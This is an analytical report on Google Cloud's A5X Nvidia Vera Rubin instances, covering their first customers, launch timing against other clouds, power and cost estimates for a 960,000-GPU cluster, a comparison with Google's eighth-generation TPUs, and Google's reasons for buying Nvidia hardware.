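The machines reportedly doubled the lab's speed, but how impressive that is depends on what the lab used before. Google Cloud lists memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s for a GB300 GPU, compared with 3.35 TB/s for an H100 and 4.8 TB/s for an H200. A lab moving from H100s could therefore double its speed on memory-bound work from the faster memory alone. Doubling the speed of A4X would be harder, because its GPUs have the same memory bandwidth as those in A4X Max and two-thirds of their dense four-bit arithmetic throughput.

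OpenAI ran inference for ChatGPT on GB300 systems, according to a daily.dev summary of Nvidia's April post. Google is only one of OpenAI's suppliers. OpenAI trained and served GPT-6 Astra on an Oracle cluster of more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026).

### The first A5X machine

Google had committed to Vera Rubin before it named the product A5X. In March it planned to support the rack in the second half of 2026, according to a daily.dev (2026) summary of Google's post from Nvidia's GTC conference. Its April promise of "later this year" was no more precise, and both timelines gave Google until December 31.

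Nvidia kept to its own schedule. In mid-June, Mujtaba (2026) reported in *The World's Top Cloud Providers Are Now Getting NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72* that Nvidia was already delivering racks to the largest cloud companies. The day before, Adshead (2026) had reported in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* that Ineffable Intelligence had chosen Google's Vera Rubin machines.

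David Silver, who founded Ineffable, led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself and then beat the world's best Go players. Ineffable wants to build what it calls superlearners, systems that learn from their own experience in simulated worlds instead of from human-written text.

On July 21, five weeks after news of the deal, NVIDIA announced that Google's first A5X instance was running for Ineffable. Cofounder Lasse Espeholt thanked both companies for "early access" and said the team was "already testing infra for our superlearners". So in July the startup was still checking that its systems worked on the new hardware, a step that comes before any large training run.

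Nvidia did not say how many GPUs Ineffable had. If an A5X instance has four GPUs, as A4X and A4X Max instances do, Google's first A5X instance could have been a small part of one rack.

*NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) called that week's rollout the "commercial arrival" of the platform. That was a generous description of Google's part, since A5X had one publicly named user, with early access, and was not yet generally available.

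### Simulated worlds on the CPU, learning on the GPU

Reinforcement learning in a simulated world involves far more traffic between CPU and GPU than training a language model to fix bugs. A language model can write thousands of tokens before a CPU has to run anything. An agent in a simulated world needs a response from that world after every action. If the world runs on the CPU and the agent's neural network on the GPU, each step goes like this:

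1. The CPU moves many copies of the world forward by a moment.
2. It sends the GPU what the agent in each copy would now see.
3. The GPU runs the neural network and picks an action for each agent.
4. The actions go back to the CPU, which can then calculate the next moment.

The GPU also has to adjust the network, using a record of what the agents did and how well it turned out. In October, Silver said this work requires a lot of computing power and a very fast path between generating experience and learning from it, according to Компьютерное Обозрение. Silver specifically mentioned the bandwidth between Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs.

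An invented example shows how much the link can matter. Suppose each of a Vera's 88 cores runs ten worlds and takes a millisecond to move all ten forward. Each of the 880 worlds produces a color image of 256 by 256 pixels, or about 0.2 megabytes, so the CPU sends 173 megabytes to its two GPUs at every step. The neural network then takes half a millisecond to choose the actions, whose data is small enough to ignore.

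| Link between CPU and GPUs | Speed toward the GPUs | Transfer | Whole step | A million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe 5, one link per GPU | 0.128 TB/s | 1.35 ms | 2.85 ms | 48 minutes |
| NVLink-C2C in A4X and A4X Max | 0.45 TB/s | 0.38 ms | 1.88 ms | 31 minutes |
| NVLink-C2C in Vera Rubin | 0.9 TB/s | 0.19 ms | 1.69 ms | 28 minutes |

Both NVLink connections in the table are much faster than PCIe, the usual connection in an eight-GPU server. But Google's customers could already get most of that improvement on the Blackwell racks. Doubling the link speed again shortens each step by only about 10%, because the transfer was no longer the slowest part.

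Engineers can also move the images for one group of worlds while the CPU works on another group. If everything overlaps perfectly, a step takes as long as its slowest stage. That would be 1.35 milliseconds over PCIe and one millisecond over either version of NVLink-C2C, where the simulation is the slowest stage.

A faster CPU would help more at that point. Nvidia advertises twice the single-threaded performance of competing CPUs for Vera's cores. If the simulation took half as long, the non-overlapped step on Vera Rubin would fall from 1.69 to 1.19 milliseconds. The best outside evidence for Vera comes from a related task, orchestrating AI agents. DeepInfra, a cloud company with early access to Nvidia's products, found that this ran up to 2.2 times faster on Vera than on other CPUs.

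Memory is another reason to keep the CPU and GPU close together. Ineffable could store records of past experience in Vera's larger memory and let the GPU read them directly. In this example, raw images would fill even 1.5 TB in about 15 seconds, so engineers would have to compress the records or discard most of them.

Some simulators avoid the link by running the simulated world on the GPU, which is common in robot training. Ineffable has not published its design, but Silver's emphasis on CPU bandwidth suggests that at least part of its simulation runs on Vera. If the worlds were simpler and each sent a few hundred bytes instead of an image, bandwidth would hardly matter, but the delay on each message still could.

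### The October announcement

Google and Nvidia announced on October 21, during Nvidia's GTC conference in Berlin, that A5X would become generally available in November. ServerNews reported within hours that it would be generally available in Europe that month, but six days later Компьютерное Обозрение reported that the expansion to Europe would come after the November launch.

The second version, with Europe later, is more likely. A writer could easily shorten "next month, and later in Europe" to "next month in Europe", but would have to invent a second stage to make the opposite mistake. Google's A4 launch also supports this version, since A4 was available only in Iowa when it reached general availability. In favor of the first version, the companies made the announcement in Berlin, where a European launch would have been the natural news, and the first customer is in London.

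In Google's own summary of the month, Barrett and Bartoletti wrote only that the company had announced "updates" to A5X in Berlin. They gave no date or region.

The November launch is also unconfirmed. Google Cloud's list of GPU machines had no A5X entry on October 31, as expected if the launch was still to come. A month later, Google published *What’s new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in November* (2026). Its AI Hypercomputer entry is about Cloud Pathways, software that coordinates TPUs, and its entry for new Compute Engine machines is about Z4M, a storage series. A5X, which Google had promoted since April, would have fitted under either heading.

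This is modest evidence that A5X was delayed past November or opened to only a few customers. Google usually reports such launches, and its July and September recaps recorded general availability for three less prominent machine types. But the monthly recaps are selective, so A5X could have launched without appearing in them. The October announcement was also unreliable about dates, since it described Confidential G4 as newly available more than two months after its release.

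### WPP's demonstration

The October announcement included a second A5X user, the British advertising group WPP. WPP showed a reference design, a template for others to copy, in which AI agents do creative work for brands. The agents used Nvidia's Nemotron models and ran on A5X inside OpenShell, an Nvidia program that uses sandboxes to limit what an agent can access. For an advertising company, the sandboxes keep one client's material away from agents that don't need it.

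Nvidia was promoting the same idea more widely in Berlin. *Nvidia's Berlin GTC* (Patrizio, 2026) describes a new OpenShell reference architecture that combines Vera Rubin, separate Vera CPUs, BlueField-4 and security software to build, monitor and restrict agents. WPP's demonstration therefore also advertised several Nvidia products.

According to Компьютерное Обозрение, jobs that had needed a cluster of several machines ran on a single A5X instance. The article doesn't identify the older machines, and the comparison depends heavily on which machines they were. If an A5X instance has four GPUs, it has 1,152 gigabytes of GPU memory. Two eight-GPU H100 servers have 1,280 gigabytes in total, so a job that filled most of that memory could fit on one A5X instance. But an A4X Max instance has 1,116 gigabytes, only 3% less than the A5X, so a customer replacing H100s could have consolidated most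 such jobs a year earlier.

WPP's work was a demonstration, and no report of it includes measurements of speed or cost. It does show that a company other than Ineffable had used A5X by late October.

### What general availability would give a customer

Google's terms for A4X Max are the best available guide to how it will sell A5X, since both are bare-metal machines built on 72-GPU racks. Customers have to reserve a block of A4X Max capacity in advance, and Google offers it only in certain zones. They can't start a machine on demand or rent one at the lower Spot price. Customers can rent A4, the eight-GPU server, as a Spot machine or through the queue for unused chips.

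A4X Max customers also have to plan around maintenance. Google expects to stop each machine no more than about once every 90 days, with 90 days' notice, but doesn't guarantee that frequency. Data on the machine's local disks survives the restart. If a training job uses a whole rack, stopping one of the 18 machines interrupts the other 17 unless the customer has spares.

Each four-GPU A4X Max machine has 3.6 terabits a second of network bandwidth and about 12 terabytes of local disk. It has Arm processors and runs only Linux. Customers can't convert an existing machine into an A4X Max, so they have to create a new one and move their work to it.

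If Google sells A5X in the same way, general availability will mean that any customer can ask for a reservation and rely on Google's normal support terms. A small company that wants to try Vera Rubin for a few hours may still have to use another provider.

### "Among the first"

Google promised to be "among the first" cloud companies with Vera Rubin. By December, at least five others had either installed the rack or opened it to customers:

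| Cloud | Racks running | Open to customers |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | June 2026 | October 1 |
| Google Cloud | By July 21 | Promised for November, unconfirmed |
| Oracle | By July 21 | October 27 |
| Microsoft Azure | By July 21 | No confirmed date |
| Nebius | By late July | No confirmed date |
| AWS | Not on Nvidia's July list | December 1 |

CoreWeave was ahead on hardware. *Computing architecture redefined* (Albertson, 2026) covered its validation of the rack with Nvidia on June 30, and Nvidia calls CoreWeave the first AI cloud to get the system working. Nebius, a smaller company with data centers in Europe, had received its first rack in Finland by late July.

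Google had a customer using A5X more than a month before CoreWeave's first customer started a Vera Rubin cluster. Ineffable was using A5X by July 21. CoreWeave's first customer, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, started its cluster in early September, according to Patrizio (2026), in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*. However, Ineffable had early access to an instance, which may have been much smaller than Cognition's cluster.

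Cognition also published results, which neither of Google's A5X customers has done. It processed up to 4.8 times as many tokens as on GB200 when serving its SWE-2 model, and generated 3.8 times as many in reinforcement learning. If those are gains per GPU, SemiAnalysis' July estimates of ownership cost imply that serving a token costs about 40% as much as on GB200, which is a large saving for a real product but well short of a tenfold cut.

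Google was at best the third cloud provider to make Vera Rubin machines generally available. CoreWeave announced availability at its own conference on October 1. Oracle followed on October 27, less than a week after Google had announced a date for A5X. AWS opened its Vera Rubin machines, called P7, on December 1 (Buck, 2026, *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*). If A5X opened in November, Google was ahead of AWS by a month at most. If it had not opened by December 1, AWS overtook Google despite being absent from Nvidia's July list of clouds with running racks.

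These dates are not exactly comparable, because each company sets its own definition of availability. Customers can also learn little about supply from them. Oracle could have more racks open to the public than CoreWeave or far fewer, and a customer with a large order cares more about the number of racks than about a few weeks' difference in launch dates.

Google's network may explain some of the gap with CoreWeave. CoreWeave connected its racks with Spectrum-X switches, which Nvidia designed alongside the rack. Google had to make the same rack work with its own Virgo network, which it introduced only in April. The extra work should give Google more control over very large clusters, but it would delay the first ones.

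The companies' expansion plans are easier to compare than their current fleets, though only loosely:

- AWS and Nvidia plan to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028. That is about twice Google's 960,000 figure, but it isn't limited to Rubin chips.
- Oracle plans to expand its clusters to several gigawatts.
- Microsoft and the French AI company Mistral plan to use tens of thousands of GPUs for Vera Rubin systems in Europe.

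Google's 960,000 is the largest of these figures that refers specifically to Rubin GPUs, and unlike AWS's plan it has no date.

"Among the first" is accurate for installing the hardware and for giving an outside company access to it. It is only loosely true for general availability, since two competitors had opened their machines before November. AWS's P7 announcement also came with a more modest performance claim than the A5X announcement. Buck said the largest P7 machine has 2.3 times the GPU compute of its GB300 predecessor, which matches the difference in dense four-bit arithmetic between the two racks.

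## Electricity, spending and Google's own chips against the 960,000 figure

The network that Google designed for A5X can connect up to 80,000 Rubin GPUs at one site and 960,000 across several sites. Google has given no date for a cluster of either size. But Nvidia's power figures can help estimate how much electricity such a cluster would need, and the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, can help estimate whether Google could pay for it.

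### Power for 960,000 GPUs

NVIDIA's reference design for a 100-megawatt data center holds 40,000 Rubin GPUs. At that ratio, 80,000 GPUs need 200 megawatts and 960,000 need 2.4 gigawatts.

The design assumes the operator uses MaxLPS, an Nvidia package of power management software and warm-water cooling. Nvidia says it fits up to 40% more GPUs into the same power supply. Without it, 80,000 GPUs would need about 280 megawatts and 960,000 about 3.4 gigawatts. These larger figures are safer for now, because in October ServerNews reported that Google and Nvidia were still exploring MaxLPS for Google's Vera Rubin racks, and Компьютерное Обозрение wrote that they were testing it.

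Data centers usually reserve enough power for every rack to run at its maximum at the same time. Racks rarely do, because GPUs draw less power while they wait for data or save a checkpoint. Nvidia estimates that a data center with a gigawatt of power typically uses about 600 megawatts (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The MaxLPS software measures what each rack uses, reassigns the unused power to other racks in its group, and resets the limit on each GPU every few seconds. This lets the operator install more racks than the supply could run at full power. In one of Nvidia's examples, a group of racks with a power budget of 540 kilowatts leaves 170 kilowatts unused, enough for another rack.

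The 40% gain is a projection, up from the 30% that Nvidia advertised in March. In inference tests with DeepSeek-R1, Nvidia cut the power reserved for each Vera Rubin rack from 136 kilowatts to 101, which allows 35% more racks on the same power supply. Training uses more power, so it leaves less for extra racks. The full gain also requires a building that can cool its racks with water at 45 degrees Celsius. Nvidia says a site in Ireland might need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona might need it for much of the year.

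The 100 megawatts almost certainly include cooling and other overhead as well as the computers. Nvidia's overview of MaxLPS uses the same ratio, 400 GPUs per megawatt, and assumes a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.1. PUE is a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers, so about 909 kilowatts of each megawatt would reach the racks. Nvidia puts the maximum for a Vera Rubin rack at 227 kilowatts, so this is enough for four racks, or 288 GPUs, at full power. Fitting 400 GPUs instead is a gain of 39%, almost exactly what Nvidia advertises. If the megawatt covered only the computers, the gain would be 26%.

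But this calculation gives every kilowatt that reaches the computers to the GPU racks. It leaves nothing for storage or for the switches in Google's networks. Nvidia also describes a less efficient site, where overhead takes 20 of every 100 megawatts. The table shows how much the total depends on these assumptions:

| Assumption | 80,000 GPUs | 960,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 101 kilowatts per rack, as in Nvidia's inference test, PUE of 1.1 | 0.12 GW | 1.5 GW |
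| Nvidia's reference design with MaxLPS | 0.20 GW | 2.4 GW |
| The same design without MaxLPS | 0.28 GW | 3.4 GW |
| 227 kilowatts per rack, 20% overhead | 0.32 GW | 3.8 GW |

A Rubin GPU alone can draw up to 2.3 kilowatts, but the first row's 101 kilowatts per rack provide only 1.4 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the other equipment. That is enough for a GPU that spends most of its time waiting for memory, but one training a model would slow down.

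For comparison, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces reference design for gargantuan gigawatt scale Omniverse DSX data centers* lists a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, part of the Stargate project, and a 2-gigawatt site in Georgia that belongs to the data center company Switch. A full A5X site would need roughly a quarter of Abilene's power, or less with MaxLPS, which is large but not extraordinary by 2026 standards. All 960,000 GPUs would need two to three times as much power as Abilene, so the hard part would be finding a dozen A5X sites.

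Google is buying power and space on a large scale. In *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, Rijo (2026) reports from Alphabet's October filing that the company had $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that had not yet started. Alphabet had also guaranteed $98.5 billion of other companies' obligations for data centers and power equipment. These sums are in dollars and cover all of Google's businesses, so they don't show how many megawatts A5X could have.

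### The price of the racks

Nvidia doesn't publish a price for Vera Rubin NVL72, but SemiAnalysis estimated in July that one Rubin GPU costs its operator $3.57 an hour, or about $31,000 a year, including hardware, electricity and the data center. At that rate, a full site of 80,000 GPUs would cost roughly $2.5 billion a year, and 960,000 would cost roughly $30 billion a year.

If hardware makes up 60% to 80% of the total and the operator spreads its cost over four to five years, the racks for 960,000 GPUs would cost between $72 billion and $120 billion, or $5.4 million to $9 million per rack. Google's real price could be outside this range. Every extra million dollars per rack adds $13 billion to the hardware cost.

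At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity is only 4% to 6% of the annual cost of ownership. Running 2.4 gigawatts all year costs about $1.3 billion, and running 3.4 gigawatts costs about $1.8 billion. Google would have much more trouble getting the power than paying for it, which explains why Nvidia advertises output per megawatt so heavily.

### Alphabet's budget

Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that Alphabet expected to spend about $200 billion on capital projects in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. The racks for 960,000 GPUs would take between 36% and 60% of the 2026 budget, or 24% to 40% of the 2027 one. Alphabet could therefore pay for them over two or three years, but it would have to delay much of its other spending, because the same budget has to cover TPUs, buildings, and the machines that run Google Search and YouTube.

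Alphabet has raised its 2026 forecast since the Next conference. Capital Brief's *Alphabet shares surge as Google Cloud delivers record revenue growth* reported a range of $180 billion to $190 billion with the first-quarter results. Kataria (2026) wrote in *Alphabet postQ* that Alphabet raised it again in July, and *Earnings Intelligence* from FN2, an earnings summary site, gives the new range as $195 billion to $205 billion.

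| Results for | Capital spending forecast for 2026 | Google Cloud's revenue growth over a year | Revenue backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $180 billion to $190 billion | 63% | Over $460 billion |
| Second quarter | $195 billion to $205 billion | 82% | $514 billion |
| Third quarter | About $200 billion | 103% | $567.7 billion, for all of Alphabet |

The midpoint of the forecast rose by about $15 billion after April. If Google had spent all of that increase on Vera Rubin racks, it could have bought 120,000 to 200,000 GPUs by the estimate above, well short of 960,000. The planned $100 billion increase for 2027 would be enough for 800,000 to 1.3 million. So if Google builds the full cluster, most of the money would probably come from the budgets for 2027 and later.

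There is stronger evidence of customer demand than of a Rubin order. Google Cloud's revenue reached $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and its operating income rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion over a year, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). To cover $30 billion a year in ownership costs and keep its current profit margin of 36%, Google Cloud would have to earn about $47 billion a year from the 960,000 GPUs. That would add 38% to its revenue at the third-quarter rate, which is plausible for a business that has just doubled in a year.

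The backlog, which is contracted revenue that Google hasn't yet earned, supports the same conclusion, with some caveats. The third-quarter figure is for Alphabet as a whole, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Rijo notes that $16.8 billion of it comes from Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns. And many of these contracts may be for TPUs or Gemini.

Alphabet had also promised to buy $924.4 billion of goods and services, including chips, servers, electricity and video rights. That is several times what 960,000 Rubin GPUs would cost, but the total covers so many kinds of purchases that it isn't evidence of an order for them.

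Cash is tighter than these sums suggest. Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more than it took in during the third quarter, after a shortfall of $5.9 billion in the second. In June it raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. According to Gerut, the stock fell more than 11% in after-hours trading on the day Alphabet reported its results in October, although Google Cloud had done well. Alphabet can still raise money on this scale, but its spending plans now depend partly on investors remaining patient.

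### Could Nvidia supply them?

Google would have to receive about 128 racks a week to install 13,333 in two years. Nvidia counts a total of 1,296 Nvidia chips and HBM4 memory stacks in each rack, so the full cluster would need more than 17 million. Nearly 7.7 million of those would be HBM4 stacks, which memory makers had trouble producing at the speed Nvidia first wanted.

For comparison, a national AI project in Japan plans to use 27,500 Rubin GPUs, about a third of one full A5X site. The AWS expansion that Buck describes averages a million Nvidia GPUs a year. If Nvidia can deliver that many to AWS, it should be able to supply Google with 960,000 Rubin GPUs over two or three years, although AWS's total may include cheaper or smaller chips.

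Google would have to compete with AWS and other buyers for racks. Production was still ramping up in July, when Mitchell reported that it involved more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries. In August, Nvidia's data center revenue was up 117% from a year earlier, but supply remained a concern (Kelly, 2026, *‘Now, compute is revenue’*). A shortage of any one component can delay a whole rack, so Google's share of Nvidia's output may limit the size of A5X clusters well before Google's network does.

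### TPU 8t, 8i and 8i Max

Google also has its own chips for its data centers. On the day it announced A5X, it introduced its eighth generation of TPUs, the first to come as two different chips.

TPU 8t is Google's training chip. Google joins 9,600 of these chips into a superpod, which has 121 exaflops of peak speed and two petabytes of memory, according to Vahdat and Lohmeyer. That works out to 12.6 petaflops and about 208 gigabytes per chip. The chips communicate over Google's own scale-up network, the inter-chip interconnect (ICI), which is twice as fast as in the previous generation.

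TPU 8i is for inference and reinforcement learning. Each chip has 288 gigabytes of HBM, the same as a Rubin GPU, and 384 megabytes of SRAM, a much smaller and faster memory on the processor itself. Google tripled the SRAM and wrote that this lets the chip hold "massive KV Caches entirely on silicon". If that means in the SRAM alone, the arithmetic doesn't support it. An attention layer in Nemotron 3 Super stores about one kilobyte per token in the KV cache, so 384 megabytes would hold only about 6,250 tokens for a model with 60 such layers. The cache for most of a long conversation would still have to be in HBM.

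The other changes to 8i are meant to reduce delay. Data on Google's scale-up network can pass through several chips before reaching its destination, and Google more than halved the maximum number of steps. It also added a circuit for group operations such as all-reduce, and says this circuit cuts delay on the chip by up to a factor of five. The same kinds of delay slow mixture-of-experts models on Nvidia's racks.

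Google says that 8i gives 80% more inference performance per dollar than its predecessor. That cuts the cost of the same work by about 44%, far less than the tenfold reduction Nvidia advertised for Vera Rubin. The two figures can't be compared directly, because Nvidia chose an unusually high speed for its comparison and Google didn't state the conditions of its own.

In November, Google announced TPU 8i Max alongside the confidential TPU 8tx. The 8i Max puts two 8i dies in one package with 384 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that runs at 17.2 TB/s, according to *What’s new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in November*. This is double the bandwidth of the 8i but only a third more capacity, up from 288 gigabytes. Dotson (2026), in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*, incorrectly reported that the new chip has double the HBM of the 8i.

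This matters because Google presents 8i Max as a chip for very long inputs. Two separate 8i chips have 576 gigabytes between them, so 8i Max has a third less memory for the same amount of computing. Its advantage is that it fits twice the silicon into the same rack, and its two dies share a package instead of communicating over a network. Compared with a Rubin GPU, it has a third more memory and 10% less bandwidth. It could read its entire memory about 45 times a second, compared with 67 for Rubin. It can therefore keep more long conversations in memory than Rubin, but it takes longer to read them all.

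### 134,000 TPUs or 80,000 GPUs

Google's limits for a single Virgo network are 134,000 TPU 8t chips, which is almost exactly 14 superpods, or 80,000 Rubin GPUs. The number of chips says little about which is more powerful, and the peak speeds are comparable only in the same number format. Google's April post didn't state the format behind the 121 exaflops. The table therefore shows both possibilities, with Rubin's speeds counting every number and skipping no zeros:

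| | 134,000 TPU 8t | 80,000 Rubin GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed if Google's figure is for four-bit numbers | 1,690 exaflops | 2,800 exaflops |
| Peak speed if Google's figure is for eight-bit numbers | 1,690 exaflops | 1,400 exaflops |
| Chip memory | 28 petabytes | 23 petabytes |
| Chips on one scale-up network | 9,600 | 72 |

The figure is more likely to be for four-bit numbers, because companies usually advertise a chip's fastest format. If so, a full site of Rubin GPUs would have about 1.7 times the peak speed of a full site of TPUs. If the figure is for eight-bit numbers, the TPUs would be about 20% ahead. Google claims more than a million TPUs across several sites. If the figure is for four-bit numbers, a million TPU 8t chips would reach 12,600 exaflops, while 960,000 Rubin GPUs would reach 33,600.

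The last row of the table favors the TPUs. On TPU 8t, engineers can spread a model over 9,600 chips before any data has to cross Virgo. But while any two GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack are one switch apart, data moving between two chips in a superpod may have to pass through others. Distant chips therefore communicate more slowly than neighbors, and software has to account for the distance when placing the parts of a model.

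Neither comparison shows how fast a real model would train. That depends on how much of its peak speed each chip achieves, and Google has published no test of TPU 8t and A5X on the same job. The comparisons also leave out power use. If a TPU 8t draws much less power than a Rubin GPU, Google could do more training with TPUs on a fixed power supply, despite their lower speed per chip.

### Why Google buys from a competitor

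Google's own explanation is customer choice. In March, Google Cloud said it was expanding the Nvidia partnership to give customers "even more options". Its customers do choose different chips. According to the monthly recaps by Barrett and Bartoletti, the AI developer AI21 trains its models on A3 machines with Nvidia GPUs, and the software company UiPath uses A3 for training and G4 for inference. Visko, which generates interactive video, and the retail software company Replenit both use TPUs. Mirendil, a new AI lab, uses both kinds of chip.

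Existing software is probably the main reason many customers stay with Nvidia, but that reason is weakening. In October, Google and Meta open-sourced TorchTPU, which lets developers use PyTorch on TPUs and was limited to selected customers in April. Version 1.0 of llm-d, released the same month, can spread inference over a mixture of TPUs and GPUs. In November, Google released TPU Sync, an open-source library for quickly moving weights and KV caches between TPUs. Nvidia's customers already had software for moving weights during reinforcement learning.

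Better software for TPUs won't persuade every customer to use them. David Silver spent years at Google DeepMind and presumably knew TPUs well, yet for Ineffable Intelligence he chose Vera Rubin and praised the fast link between its CPUs and GPUs. Customers who need graphics or want the option of moving to another cloud also have reasons to prefer Nvidia that TorchTPU doesn't address.

Another possible explanation is that Google can't make enough TPUs. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year while its backlog kept growing, so it has good reason to buy whatever chips it can get. Nvidia has its own suppliers and share of factory capacity, so buying from it should give Google more chips in total.

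Google's TPU sales weaken this explanation, because a company desperately short of TPUs would be unlikely to send them to a rival. Vahdat wrote in November that TPUs had nearly 100 customers, including AI labs, trading firms, retailers and universities, and that Google had begun to let customers install TPUs in their own data centers. In 2027, Oracle will become the first large cloud company other than Google to offer TPUs in its cloud.

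Google might sell TPUs for use in other companies' data centers if it were short of electricity rather than TPUs, because Oracle and the customers with their own data centers supply the buildings and the power. But Nvidia's GPUs wouldn't relieve a power shortage, because in Google's data centers they use power that TPUs could use. The shortage explanation for A5X therefore works only at sites where Google has spare power and too few TPUs to use it. Such sites may well exist, since chips and power connections arrive on different schedules, but Google hasn't said so.

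The third explanation is bargaining power. Google can threaten to use more TPUs if Nvidia charges too much for GPUs, and few of Nvidia's other customers can make that threat as credibly. Buying from Nvidia also protects Google if one of its own chips is late or disappoints. The strategy makes sense, but there is little evidence for it because neither company publishes what Google pays. The threat is also weak while GPUs are scarce, since Nvidia could sell the same racks to someone else. And Google has done more than it would need to just to bargain. It adapted Virgo to Nvidia's racks and is developing the Falcon protocol with Nvidia, which makes sense mainly if it expects to rent out a lot of GPUs.

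Customer demand for Nvidia's hardware is the best supported of the three explanations, and it would be enough to account for A5X even if Google had plenty of TPUs and no interest in a discount. It also fits Google's cloud business, which earns rent on either chip. From 2027, however, Oracle customers will be able to choose between Vera Rubin racks and TPUs housed outside Google's data centers, and Google will have a reason to prefer that they choose TPUs.
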